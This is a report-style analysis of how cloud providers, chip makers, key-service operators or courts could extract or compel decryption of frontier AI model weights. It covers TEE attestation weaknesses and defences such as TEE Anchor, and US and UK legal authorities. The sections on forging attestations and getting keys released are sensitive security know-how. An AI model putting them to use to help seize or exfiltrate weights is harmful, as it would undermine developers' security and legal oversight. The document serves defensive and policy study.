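Whether the key service accepts a false attestation depends on what the developer checks. Many services would accept any genuine processor running the approved software, and a false attestation signed with a stolen key could appear to meet both requirements. A service that accepts only listed processors would reject an attestation signed with a key from an unlisted machine. The provider would then have to tamper with one of the listed servers, which is harder to do in advance. Because servers need replacing, the developer would have to update the list regularly and might rely on the provider to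 say which processors to add.

A suspension order interferes with *continued running*. If the provider openly stops the model, the decrypted copy disappears with the machine's temporary keys. Any encrypted memory the provider recorded beforehand would be of little use, because Intel's processors derive a new memory key when they restart. To get the weights back into memory, the provider would need the developer to release the data key again, and a developer that had just lost its service would have good reason to refuse.

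If the developer learned of the suspension only when its machines stopped, the provider could restart the approved software on a prepared server, and an automatic key service might release the keys to it before anyone switched the service off. A developer can prevent this by making the service stop releasing keys when many machines fail at once, though the developer would then also have to restart by hand after an ordinary power cut.

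Extraction is therefore most plausible as a secret operation that begins well before any shutdown. The provider could prepare a server, wait for a routine restart and collect the key before suspending the developer. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which took effect immediately and became public the same day, would leave no time for this unless the provider had already prepared.

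No public demonstration has completed all four steps against a frontier model. The TEE.fail team attacked copies of real services, including tools for running AI workloads, but on its own machines and without anyone trying to detect it. A large provider would have better access and more engineers, but its customer may log every key request and check each processor's identity. A provider with months of secret preparation would probably succeed against a developer whose key service automatically releases keys to any genuine processor. After an announced shutdown, its chances against a careful developer look poor.

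### Chip makers and key services

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA could also defeat the protection, because they build the chips, sign the firmware and issue the certificates that make an attestation believable. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's design replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

A chip maker under orders might be able to produce a false attestation without touching a server. According to Sakurai, the chip maker knows either a processor's attestation key or the secret from which the processor derives it. The chip maker could also sign altered firmware. According to Kodalapura, who works at Intel, Intel signs the TDX module, the software that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host.

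Intel's attestations include a measurement of that module, so a developer could accept only versions that outsiders have examined. This is harder with NVIDIA's system, which Gu and colleagues found proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A developer might notice that the firmware had changed without being able to tell what the change did.

A chip maker alone has neither the encrypted weights nor access to the servers. A government would need help from both the chip maker and the provider. That isn't much of an obstacle in the United States, where AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and the three largest cloud providers are all based.

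Some developers also outsource attestation checks. Intel's Trust Authority service, for example, validates TEEs on both CPUs and GPUs. A developer that accepts its results without checking the underlying evidence relies on Intel both to build the protection and to report whether it is working.

When the provider designs the protected hardware itself, a single order to that provider may be enough to obtain the weights. HD Moore, a security researcher whom Goodin interviewed, suggested that companies with large budgets could use custom systems such as Amazon's Nitro and Google's Titanium. These are probably harder for an outsider to attack. But *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that Nitro Enclaves, unlike ordinary TEEs, depend on the hypervisor. Amazon controls both the hypervisor and the attestations, so it wouldn't need a device on the motherboard to extract the weights.

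The easiest way to extract the weights is through the operator of the key service, which can send the data key to anyone, whatever the attestation contains. If a contractor or a second cloud company runs the service, a government could order that company to release the key and the provider to hand over the encrypted files, and neither would have to attack any hardware. A developer can remove this possibility by running the service itself.

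### Proof of Cloud, TEE Anchor and similar defences

An ordinary attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. After the 2025 attacks, several groups proposed adding evidence of the machine's location or owner, so that an attacker couldn't pass off a machine in a basement as one in a guarded data center.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a second security chip in the server, the TPM, which records what software the server started with. The provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers. Whoever checks the attestation compares the TPM's records with those of the TEE, and a mismatch shows that they came from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that the method works even if all the host's software is malicious.

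One of those assumptions is that the provider won't tamper with its own hardware. The argument for it is that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. An order to extract the weights changes that calculation, because refusing may also hurt the provider, and customers might never learn of a secret attack.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. The key service then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches one the organisation has signed, which adds about five milliseconds. An attestation key stolen from a machine the organisation hasn't certified doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a particular processor. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the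 organisation's own machines.

Other schemes are similar. AMD can give a cloud provider's machines an attestation key that identifies the provider. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft Intel format for statements of who owns a machine, signed by the owner or cloud provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a register of processors and their locations. Its members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident tags, and adding a machine to the register requires a majority vote.

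| Defence | Who vouches for the machine | What happens if the provider is under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The provider | The proof remains valid, because the machine really is in the provider's data center |
| TEE Anchor, run by the provider | The provider | The provider can vouch for a machine it has tampered with |
| TEE Anchor, run by the developer | The developer | The provider can't add a machine, but could tamper with a listed one |
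| AMD's provider-specific key | AMD, for a particular provider | The attestation still correctly identifies the provider |
| Intel's ownership statements | The owner or provider | A tampered machine keeps its statement until it expires, by default after five years |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations | The provider can't add a machine alone, but could tamper with a listed one |

These schemes are useful against an outsider with a stolen attestation key. Most of them do little against the provider, because they confirm that a machine is somewhere the provider could attack it. Imamura recommends running sensitive TEEs with a neutral third party that has no incentive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates, but a provider that has received an order is no longer neutral.

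The developer-run version of TEE Anchor is the most useful here. Sakurai designed the system to let any organisation, not just a cloud company, issue its own certificates. A developer could sign the processors of servers it had inspected on delivery, and revoke all of them as soon as it learned of an order. The provider would then have to tamper with one of those servers without the developer finding out. The Alliance's tamper-evident tags could make that harder if someone independent came back to check them.

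Developers can also make their secrets harder to read from memory. TEE.fail suggests mixing a changing random value into the data, so that the same secret no longer produces the same ciphertext. In the layout Goodin describes, each 64 bits of data gets 64 bits of padding, which doubles the memory required. The increase is trivial for a 32-byte key but would add 2 TB for the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The method also addresses only attacks that read repeated ciphertext, not devices that redirect memory.

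For its most sensitive models, a developer could require a person to approve every key release. The provider would then need to deceive that person as well as get past the software's checks. Someone would have to be on call to approve a new release whenever a server failed, which might be acceptable for a model on a few dozen machines but hardly for a service on thousands.

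## Whom the law can compel to decrypt or surrender weights

A developer can make every key release depend on a person's approval, but a court can order that person to approve a release. The law may therefore give a government access that the provider's engineers can't give it. How much a court can demand depends largely on what the recipient of the order already has.

### Produce, unlock or build

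An *order to produce* requires someone to hand over what they hold in its existing form, so a provider with an encrypted checkpoint would hand over ciphertext. An *order to unlock* requires a key holder to surrender the key or use it to decrypt the data. An *order to build access* requires someone who can't open the data now to create a way to open it.

| Recipient | Order to produce | Order to unlock | Order to build access |
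|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Encrypted files, usage records | Decrypt with root keys it hosts | Copy data keys during uploads, or tamper with a server |
| Developer | Weights, code, checkpoints | Surrender or use its keys | Seldom necessary |
| Outside key custodian | Access logs, encrypted key backups | Surrender the key, or approve the provider's requests | Remove a safeguard that stops it using the key alone |
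| Chip maker | Technical documents | Surrender a signing key or a chip's attestation secret | Sign altered firmware or a false attestation |

Decrypting files with a customer-managed key could count as either unlocking or building. AWS can't export such a key from its hardware, but it could use the key to decrypt files if it first overrode the developer's policy. A government would call that unlocking, because AWS holds the key, but AWS could reply that it would have to write new software. The government's argument would be stronger if AWS's support staff could replace the policy through an existing procedure, and weaker if AWS had to reprogram its key service.

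### BitLocker, Lavabit and Apple

A company can easily comply with an order to unlock data if it stores a readable key. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the BitLocker recovery keys to three laptops in Guam, where investigators suspected fraud in a Covid unemployment programme. Microsoft handed them over, Forbes reported in January 2026. It had the keys because Windows can save a copy to the user's Microsoft account, as it had for these users. Microsoft told Forbes that it gets about 20 such requests a year and often can't help because the user never stored the key with the company.

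In 2013 the FBI wanted information about Edward Snowden, a customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. A court ordered Lavabit to surrender the private keys that protected its connections with all of its roughly 400,000 users. The founder, Ladar Levison, first supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the FBI got a usable copy. Levison provided one after two days and closed the service.

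A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit in 2014, but only because the company hadn't raised its main objections in time. The court didn't decide whether the government could demand a key that exposed every user's traffic to reach one user's. That question would come up again if a key custodian used one root key for many customers, or if a government demanded NVIDIA's signing key to reach one developer's GPUs.

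The best-known order requiring a company to build access came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California told Apple to write software removing the limits on passcode guesses from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on the challenge.

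Another magistrate judge, in New York, refused a similar request that month. The judge concluded that the government was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to give it (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Apple already knew how to extract data from that phone, which ran older software. So even a company with the technical means may have a good objection if no statute requires it to help. Neither magistrate's decision binds other courts.

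In the California case, the Justice Department noted in a footnote citing Lavabit that it could instead ask for Apple's source code and software signing key. Apple would then have faced orders to produce and unlock rather than an order to build access, and the FBI would have built the access itself. A chip maker could face the same demand, because whoever has its signing key can make altered firmware look genuine.

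### Preservation requests and warrants

American investigators usually get customer data from cloud companies through the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its main procedures are in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and the easiest to use is the preservation request. Without involving a judge, a government agency can ask a provider to preserve records and other evidence in the provider's possession while the agency seeks a court order. The provider must comply for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request.

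An agency could therefore have a provider preserve a copy of a developer's encrypted checkpoints for about six months by sending two letters. The provider has to take "all necessary steps", which arguably include preserving any root keys and key records in its own key service, since the files would be useless without them. The duty doesn't cover an external key, because the provider doesn't possess it. The duty also doesn't let the agency stop the developer's machines or lock the developer out of its account.

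Investigators normally need a warrant to read the files. A judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred or is occurring and that the account contains evidence of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The warrant must also describe the data to be seized. Because it requires a suspected crime, a warrant is a poor tool for dealing with a model that is dangerous but legal. However, a developer that wilfully defied an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could be committing a crime, and the weights might be evidence of it.

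The government doesn't have to notify the developer of a warrant served on the provider. The provider may tell the developer unless a judge forbids it, for example because of the risk that someone will destroy evidence. Justice Department policy generally limits such gag orders to a year. A developer with an external key might find out anyway, because its key manager would receive an unusual request to decrypt.

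The developer would have little recourse against a provider that obeyed a warrant or court order, because the U.S. Code bars lawsuits against providers for giving information or assistance in accordance with one. One kind of disclosure order requires less evidence than a warrant, and a provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it if the records are "unusually voluminous" or compliance would be an undue burden. A 14 TB checkpoint is voluminous, but copying it within the provider's own network isn't much of a burden.

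### Do weights count as communications?

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented data processing in mind, and it covers the contents of a "wire or electronic communication". The Act defines electronic communications broadly enough to include most transfers of data over a network, so the definition probably covers a developer's upload of a checkpoint to object storage, even though a file of weights isn't a message to anyone.

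The Act also applies to material that a storage or computing service creates by processing what a customer sent it. Training fits that description quite well, because the developer sends in text and the provider's machines turn it into weights. It is less clear whether the Act covers weights that exist only in the memory of a rented machine, because the developer's own program created them and the provider may never have stored them as a file.

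Two other conditions apply. The provider must offer its storage or processing to the public, which the large clouds do, though it's debatable whether a data center built for a single developer qualifies. The provider must also hold the data solely to provide storage or processing, without permission to use the contents for other services. Amazon's ordinary storage of a developer's private checkpoints probably meets this condition, but a copy that Amazon held to sell access to the model through Bedrock might not.

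If the Act didn't cover the weights, investigators could still use an ordinary search warrant to get them, or perhaps a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. The weights could then have less protection, because the Act limits the government as well as the provider. Courts would probably treat stored weights as covered, since excluding them would also reduce protection for ordinary business files in the cloud.

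### The CLOUD Act and data stored abroad

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had persuaded an appeals court that a US warrant didn't reach emails stored in Ireland. Under the U.S. Code, a provider must now preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is located. Moving a checkpoint from Virginia to Dublin therefore doesn't put it beyond a US warrant served on Amazon. The developer's ownership of the weights doesn't matter either, because according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the test is whether the provider possesses or controls the data.

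The CLOUD Act is "encryption neutral," as the Justice Department describes it. It gives investigators no new authority to make a provider decrypt data, and it doesn't stop a provider from helping. The department wrote this partly to reassure foreign governments, but the description is more believable because it also concedes a limit on the department's own powers. Investigators can use a warrant to collect ciphertext from a provider's data centers around the world, but if the provider lacks the key, the government has to order someone else to supply it.

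Choosing a foreign custodian for its key may not help an American developer much. A US court may lack jurisdiction over a small Swiss firm with no American business, and so be unable to order it to release the key. But the court has jurisdiction over the developer, and if the developer can tell the custodian to release the key, the court can order it to do so. An arrangement in which the developer couldn't retrieve its own key would avoid this, but the developer would then depend on the custodian for its most valuable asset.

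### Asking the business customer first

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) advises prosecutors who want a business's data to go first to the business itself, because a cloud company may hold records of organisations not suspected of wrongdoing. A later department paper quotes the advice as applying "if practical, and if doing so will not compromise the investigation".

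This suits a cooperative developer, which can find the right checkpoint, decrypt it and argue about its trade secrets before handing anything over. It offers little protection to a developer that the government distrusts. Such a developer could compromise an investigation by erasing a key in seconds, so prosecutors would have a good reason to approach the provider first. They could do so even without a good reason, because the guidance doesn't bind them, according to a law firm's note on LexBlog.

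The government can also combine the two approaches. Cisco noted in its comments on the guidance that even when the business is under investigation, the government can make the provider preserve the data while the parties argue about production. If a developer holds its own keys, this would preserve the ciphertext, but the key could still be lost or destroyed.

### Why a company can't plead the Fifth

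The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. Individuals sometimes invoke it to refuse to reveal a passcode, but courts disagree about when they may. Companies don't have this right, and the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation can't use it to refuse to produce its records.

An executive can't refuse on the company's behalf either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court required the head of two companies to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him. Prosecutors may not tell a jury that the individual produced the records, but they can use the records against the company. An encryption key that a developer keeps in a file or an HSM is company property, and a court would very probably treat it like those records.

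Splitting the key among five employees wouldn't create a privilege, because a court could order the company to have them assemble it. The law is less clear when a passphrase exists only in one employee's memory, since revealing it looks more like testimony. Relying on that would be a large risk for a frontier developer, because a court might still compel disclosure and the employee might leave.

The company can still argue that an order is too broad, that it exposes unrelated models, or that no statute authorises it. It could offer to decrypt one checkpoint instead of surrendering a root key that protects all of them. Lavabit's experience suggests that a company should make these arguments early and in full.

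Destroying the key after an order is far more dangerous than contesting the order. Under federal law, a person who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation or a matter before a federal agency faces up to 20 years in prison. The offence can cover destruction in anticipation of an investigation, so an employee who erased the key after hearing a rumour of a warrant could be guilty. The judge who issued the order could also hold the company in contempt. In a civil case, a judge may let the jury assume that the lost material would have hurt the company's case.

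In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction after its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to avoid the same outcome.

Deleting old keys on a routine schedule is normally legal if nobody expects an investigation. A key service that keeps its keys only in memory, and loses them when the provider cuts the power, is harder to judge. The developer could say it chose the design for security, but prosecutors could look for messages showing that it wanted to defeat a future order. Once the developer knew of an order, a court could require it to back up the keys.

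### Lu's Fourth Amendment argument

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the Constitution limits what the government can make cloud providers do to encrypted workloads. Lu was mainly concerned with general monitoring rules, not orders about one customer. A draft Commerce Department rule of January 2024 would have made providers report foreign customers they knew to be training powerful models. It didn't require them to go looking for such customers, and Lu's objections are strongest against a rule that did. The part about privacy concerns the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It has four premises:

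1. A provider that inspects a customer's data because the government requires it is acting as the government's agent.
2. A customer that encrypts its data can reasonably expect the data to stay private.
3. The customer keeps that expectation when it stores the data with a provider.
4. Accepting the provider's terms of service doesn't amount to consenting to a search.

If all four are true, forced access is a search, and the government normally needs a warrant for it.

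The *agency* premise matters because the Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act as agents of the government. Courts have allowed Google and Facebook to scan for images of child sexual abuse, reasoning that the companies did so voluntarily even though the law required them to report what they found. Cloud providers could likewise say that they were enforcing their own rules against harmful uses. Lu doubts that this argument would work for inspections that began only when a new law required them. A provider that acted on an order about one named developer would almost certainly be a government agent, since it would be following the government's instructions.

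Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, which the police generally can't open without a warrant. In 2001, the legal scholar Orin Kerr instead compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, and argued that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from someone working out what a text means. Drawing on other scholars, Lu answers that an outsider can learn a language or guess a simple code but can't guess a modern key, so encryption shuts people out as a lock does.

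Lu also relies on later Supreme Court decisions that gave phone contents and location records special protection, largely because such data reveal so much about a person's private life. Weights reveal much less, though Lu points out that training data can include health and financial records. A court might still protect weights as confidential business property, but the analogy with phones is weaker than Lu's general account of cloud data suggests.

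The *third-party doctrine* is an obstacle to the third premise. Under it, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court used it in 1979 to let police collect the numbers a person had dialled. Lu distinguishes such records from contents. A provider's logs of how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, would probably be unprotected, while the encrypted files would remain private. The government could use the logs to find the likely checkpoints before applying for a warrant to seize them.

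Courts are split on whether accepting a provider's terms of service weakens a customer's protection against searches. One federal court found that a OneDrive user had agreed to searches by accepting Microsoft's terms, but an appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that an email provider's contractual right of access didn't end its customers' privacy. Lu thinks the large clouds' terms are too vague to count as consent, because no provider states in them that it will inspect customers' content for the police. But a frontier developer has probably read its contract, so its lawyers would have trouble claiming that it misunderstood the terms.

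Even if a court accepted all of this, the government could fix the problem by getting a warrant. Lu's argument is strong against a standing duty to inspect everyone's encrypted workloads, but it gives a single developer much less protection against an order backed by probable cause.

### Can forced decryption be forced speech?

Lu's other argument is one the provider could raise. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things, and several courts have treated computer code as expression. In *Junger v. Daley*, for example, an appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

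Lu then argues that a cloud provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy, so ordering the provider to write a decryption tool would make it express a view it rejects. A court would have to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the order is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu concludes that a back door into all customers' accounts would fail this test because few customers train dangerous models, and those who do could add their own encryption.

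Critics reply that much code is purely functional. If only a few engineers ever see a tool that copies a key out of memory, it is hard to say what message the tool conveys or to whom. Lu answers that code can be both functional and expressive, and that the back door would contradict the provider's public promises. The point about promises seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because it would imply that a company could turn almost any technical requirement into forced speech by first promising customers not to comply.

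The narrowness of an order matters too. In the San Bernardino case, the government stressed that it wanted to open only one phone, and Lu contrasts such an order with a general back door. A demand for one developer's weights would be more like the single-phone order if the tool worked only on that developer's machines, but more like a general back door if NVIDIA had to sign firmware that every H100 would accept.

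### The Defense Production Act

The government may also want weights without alleging a crime. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

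Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Agencies regularly use the power to prioritize orders. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so few courts have considered how far it goes.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon could make. The first is for the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The Pentagon would argue that the weights were the same and only the terms differed, while Anthropic would argue that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government on the first demand. The second is that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which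 looks much more like making a new product and would also raise First Amendment questions.

Neither demand requires Anthropic to give up the weights, because it could run the model on its own rented machines and give the Pentagon access. A demand for a copy of the weights would fall between the two. Anthropic wouldn't have to make anything new, since the file already exists, but it doesn't sell copies for customers to keep. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Moonshot AI, which publishes its weights, would have a harder time making that objection if it were an American company.

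The Act's history also counts against using it to seize weights. The original version had a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could reasonably infer that the remaining power to allocate goods doesn't include taking them. The government would reply that the president may allocate materials on whatever conditions he considers necessary. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on similar grounds.

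The allocation power might work better for stopping computation than for reading a model. A cloud provider's data centers are plainly facilities, and the president could try to assign the machines a developer uses to defence work. That would halt a training run without requiring the encryption key, but it would also stretch a rarely used power.

President Biden used a different part of the Act, Title VII, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, who had their model weights, and how the weights were protected. The reports didn't include a copy of the weights.

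The DPA is still in force under a temporary extension. Most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The president signed a stopgap spending law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, which extended the DPA for as long as the stopgap lasts. The stopgap ends on December 11, 2026, or earlier if Congress passes full-year funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the DPA by five years and change some of its powers.

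The Act lapsed for a few weeks in late 2025. Another lapse would stop agencies from issuing new priority contracts, but existing ones would remain in force. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still place new orders under some existing contracts. A lapse would therefore weaken the government's position less if it already had a suitable contract with the developer.

Violating a DPA order is a crime. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, and the judge's decision can take days. Service through an API can stop or resume in the meantime. But once the government has a copy of the weights, a judge can order it to return that copy but can't guarantee that no others exist. A developer would therefore need the judge to suspend the order before it handed over the weights.

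### Keys and technical capability in Britain

British law separates orders to unlock data from orders to build new tools more clearly than American law does. Under Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which covers unlocking, authorities who have lawfully obtained encrypted data can serve a notice on someone they reasonably believe has the key. The recipient can usually comply by decrypting the data, and must surrender the key itself only in special circumstances. Knowingly refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

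British companies, unlike American ones, can claim a privilege against self-incrimination, but it might not protect them from having to disclose an encryption key. In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal in London reasoned that a key exists independently of a suspect's will, much like a blood sample. The judges accepted that knowing the key could sometimes be incriminating, and left it to trial judges to prevent unfair use of that fact.

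The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a technical capability notice to a telecommunications operator, a category wide enough to include many cloud services. The notice can require the operator to build and maintain the ability to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. The minister must consider the notice's technical feasibility and cost, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The operator normally can't reveal that the notice exists. Obtaining any particular data still requires a separate warrant.

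This wording would affect each way of holding keys differently. A root key in the provider's own service is the easiest target. With an external key, the provider still encrypts the files, so a minister might require it to keep copies of future data keys. If the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, the provider hasn't applied the protection, so the notice probably can't require the provider to remove it. The authorities would then have to serve a key notice on the developer.

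In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a notice of this kind, ordering it to provide access to data under Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts iCloud backups with keys held only on users' devices. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users the next month and took the case to a tribunal. It couldn't switch off the encryption for existing users because it didn't have their keys, so it said they would have to do this themselves.

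The US government objected, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Press reports that October described a new notice limited to British users' data. A cloud provider could follow Apple's example and withdraw a security feature from British customers, in this case external keys or confidential computing. That would leave new customers less protected but wouldn't decrypt anything a developer had already stored.

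### Two countries' orders

A provider that operates in several countries can face conflicting legal obligations. Suppose an American developer keeps encrypted weights in Amazon's London data center. A British authority orders Amazon to hand them over, while US law forbids Amazon to disclose a customer's files to a foreign government or to export the model without a license.

Britain and the United States have a CLOUD Act agreement meant to prevent such conflicts. It wouldn't help here, because foreign orders under these agreements may not target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. Britain would have to ask the US government for help under an older treaty procedure, which the US Department of Justice admits can take many months. A government that wanted to stop a model within a week would more likely order Amazon to shut down the machines in London, which requires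 no disclosure.

The American procedure for resolving conflicts between countries' laws is also of limited use to American developers. Under the U.S. Code, a provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel a demand because complying would break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. The provider can do this only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident. So Microsoft could use this procedure for a British developer's weights but not for OpenAI's. Where the procedure doesn't apply, a US court could still weigh the two countries' interests under older, judge-made rules.

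During such a challenge, the provider normally must preserve the data but does not have to hand them over. This favours a government that only wants a copy preserved. It also gives a developer that holds its own key time to go to court in both countries, although each court could threaten to punish it for obeying the other court.

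## How far frontier developers are protected in practice

An order to a provider can reach whatever the provider has, and some providers have much more than encrypted files. A few already run the developer's model as a service of their own. Commercial arrangements fall into roughly four types:

| Situation | Who operates the accounts holding the weights | Does the provider already have a working copy? |
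|---|---|---|
| The developer rents machines, as Anthropic does from Amazon | The developer | No, but its machines have decrypted weights in memory |
| The provider resells the model, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock | The provider | Yes |
| The provider has a licence to the model, as Microsoft has from OpenAI | Each company operates its own | Very probably, for released models |
| Developer and provider are one company, as with Google's Gemini | Google | Yes, because it is the developer |

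One model can be in several of these situations at once. Anthropic rents machines from Amazon and also lets Amazon resell Claude through Bedrock, so strong protection on the rented machines wouldn't cover the Bedrock copy.

### Renting machines

Developers rent computing power on a very large scale. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS (Redmond Magazine, 2026). In a rental, the developer controls the accounts, installs its own software and decides who can log in.

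Little is publicly known about who holds the root keys to these developers' checkpoints, and developers have good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. Since AWS recommends customer-managed keys and discourages external ones, the root key is most likely stored in the provider's own hardware, and the provider could probably use it under an order. But this is a guess based on convenience, and a developer may well protect its finished models more carefully than its checkpoints.

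AWS promises that its staff can't see into customers' Nitro machines. According to a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the promise also covers data that customers send to GPUs or to Amazon's own AI chips. AWS named model weights among the data that the infrastructure operator must be unable to reach. The promise covers every Nitro machine, so developers get this protection without choosing it. Google and Microsoft sell confidential virtual machines, but customers have to choose them, so their availability doesn't show that any frontier developer uses them.

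In conference slides, AWS (2026) also reports a mathematical proof that its Nitro Isolation Engine prevents any unauthorised flow of information between virtual machines. The proof would do little to stop a government, because it applies only to the software Amazon has installed, and Amazon could replace that software.

Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, a service easily confused with Bedrock. Customers sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the data "outside the AWS boundary", according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. An order to AWS could cut off these customers' logins without giving AWS a copy of the model. But the boundary describes who is responsible for the data, and some of the service may well run on Amazon's machines because Anthropic rents so much from Amazon.

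### Reselling a model through Bedrock

AWS itself runs Claude on Bedrock. AWS's *Security* documentation states that AWS owns and manages the infrastructure for every model on the service. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that AWS sets up a separate deployment account for each developer's models, and that the developer can't access that account.

AWS designed this separation to keep developers from seeing customers' prompts, but it also prevents a developer from deleting its own model from Bedrock without AWS's help. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access. If the government had told AWS to preserve the weights, Anthropic could not have accessed the account to delete them.

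Of the four situations, this is the one where an order could achieve the most, apart from a provider owning the model outright. AWS controls the weights, the program that runs them and suitable chips, and the model is already answering customers. AWS could keep the service running after the developer objected, at least until the hardware or software needed changes that only the developer could make. A root key that Anthropic held for its own storage would not protect this copy.

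AWS has done substantial work to keep its own staff away from the weights. Mantle, its newer engine for running Bedrock models, is designed to give operators no access to customer data. The parts that handle model weights also produce signed attestations of their software, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many AI services, lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models available through Mantle. Mythos Preview is from the same family as the model the US government restricted in June, so at least one very capable model apparently runs on a resale service with attested software.

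That protects well against a dishonest AWS engineer. Its value under an order depends on who has to approve the attestation before the weights load. AWS describes Bedrock as "operated entirely by AWS", so AWS's systems probably do this, which means Amazon writes the software, signs the attestation and checks it. If Anthropic's own key service gave the approval instead, AWS would need Anthropic's cooperation to restart the model on altered software.

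A developer can sell a model through a cloud provider without sharing it with that provider, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as one of the main uses of confidential computing. They put Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services in the same category as Amazon's Bedrock. But the two ways of buying Claude through AWS show that the cloud provider billing the customer may not be the company running the model. A government would therefore have to check who runs each model on each cloud to learn which company could hand over a working copy.

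### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft rents machines to OpenAI and also has a contractual right to OpenAI's models. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) set out terms that extended Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) rights in OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights covered any models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people.

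The 2025 terms set a separate time limit on Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. These rights would end when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Research IP included models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. For other models, it excluded the architecture, weights, inference code (the program that runs a finished model) and fine-tuning code (for training it further on new data), and Microsoft kept its rights to these.

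Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. The announcement doesn't mention research IP, so it is unclear whether the separate terms for internal models still apply.

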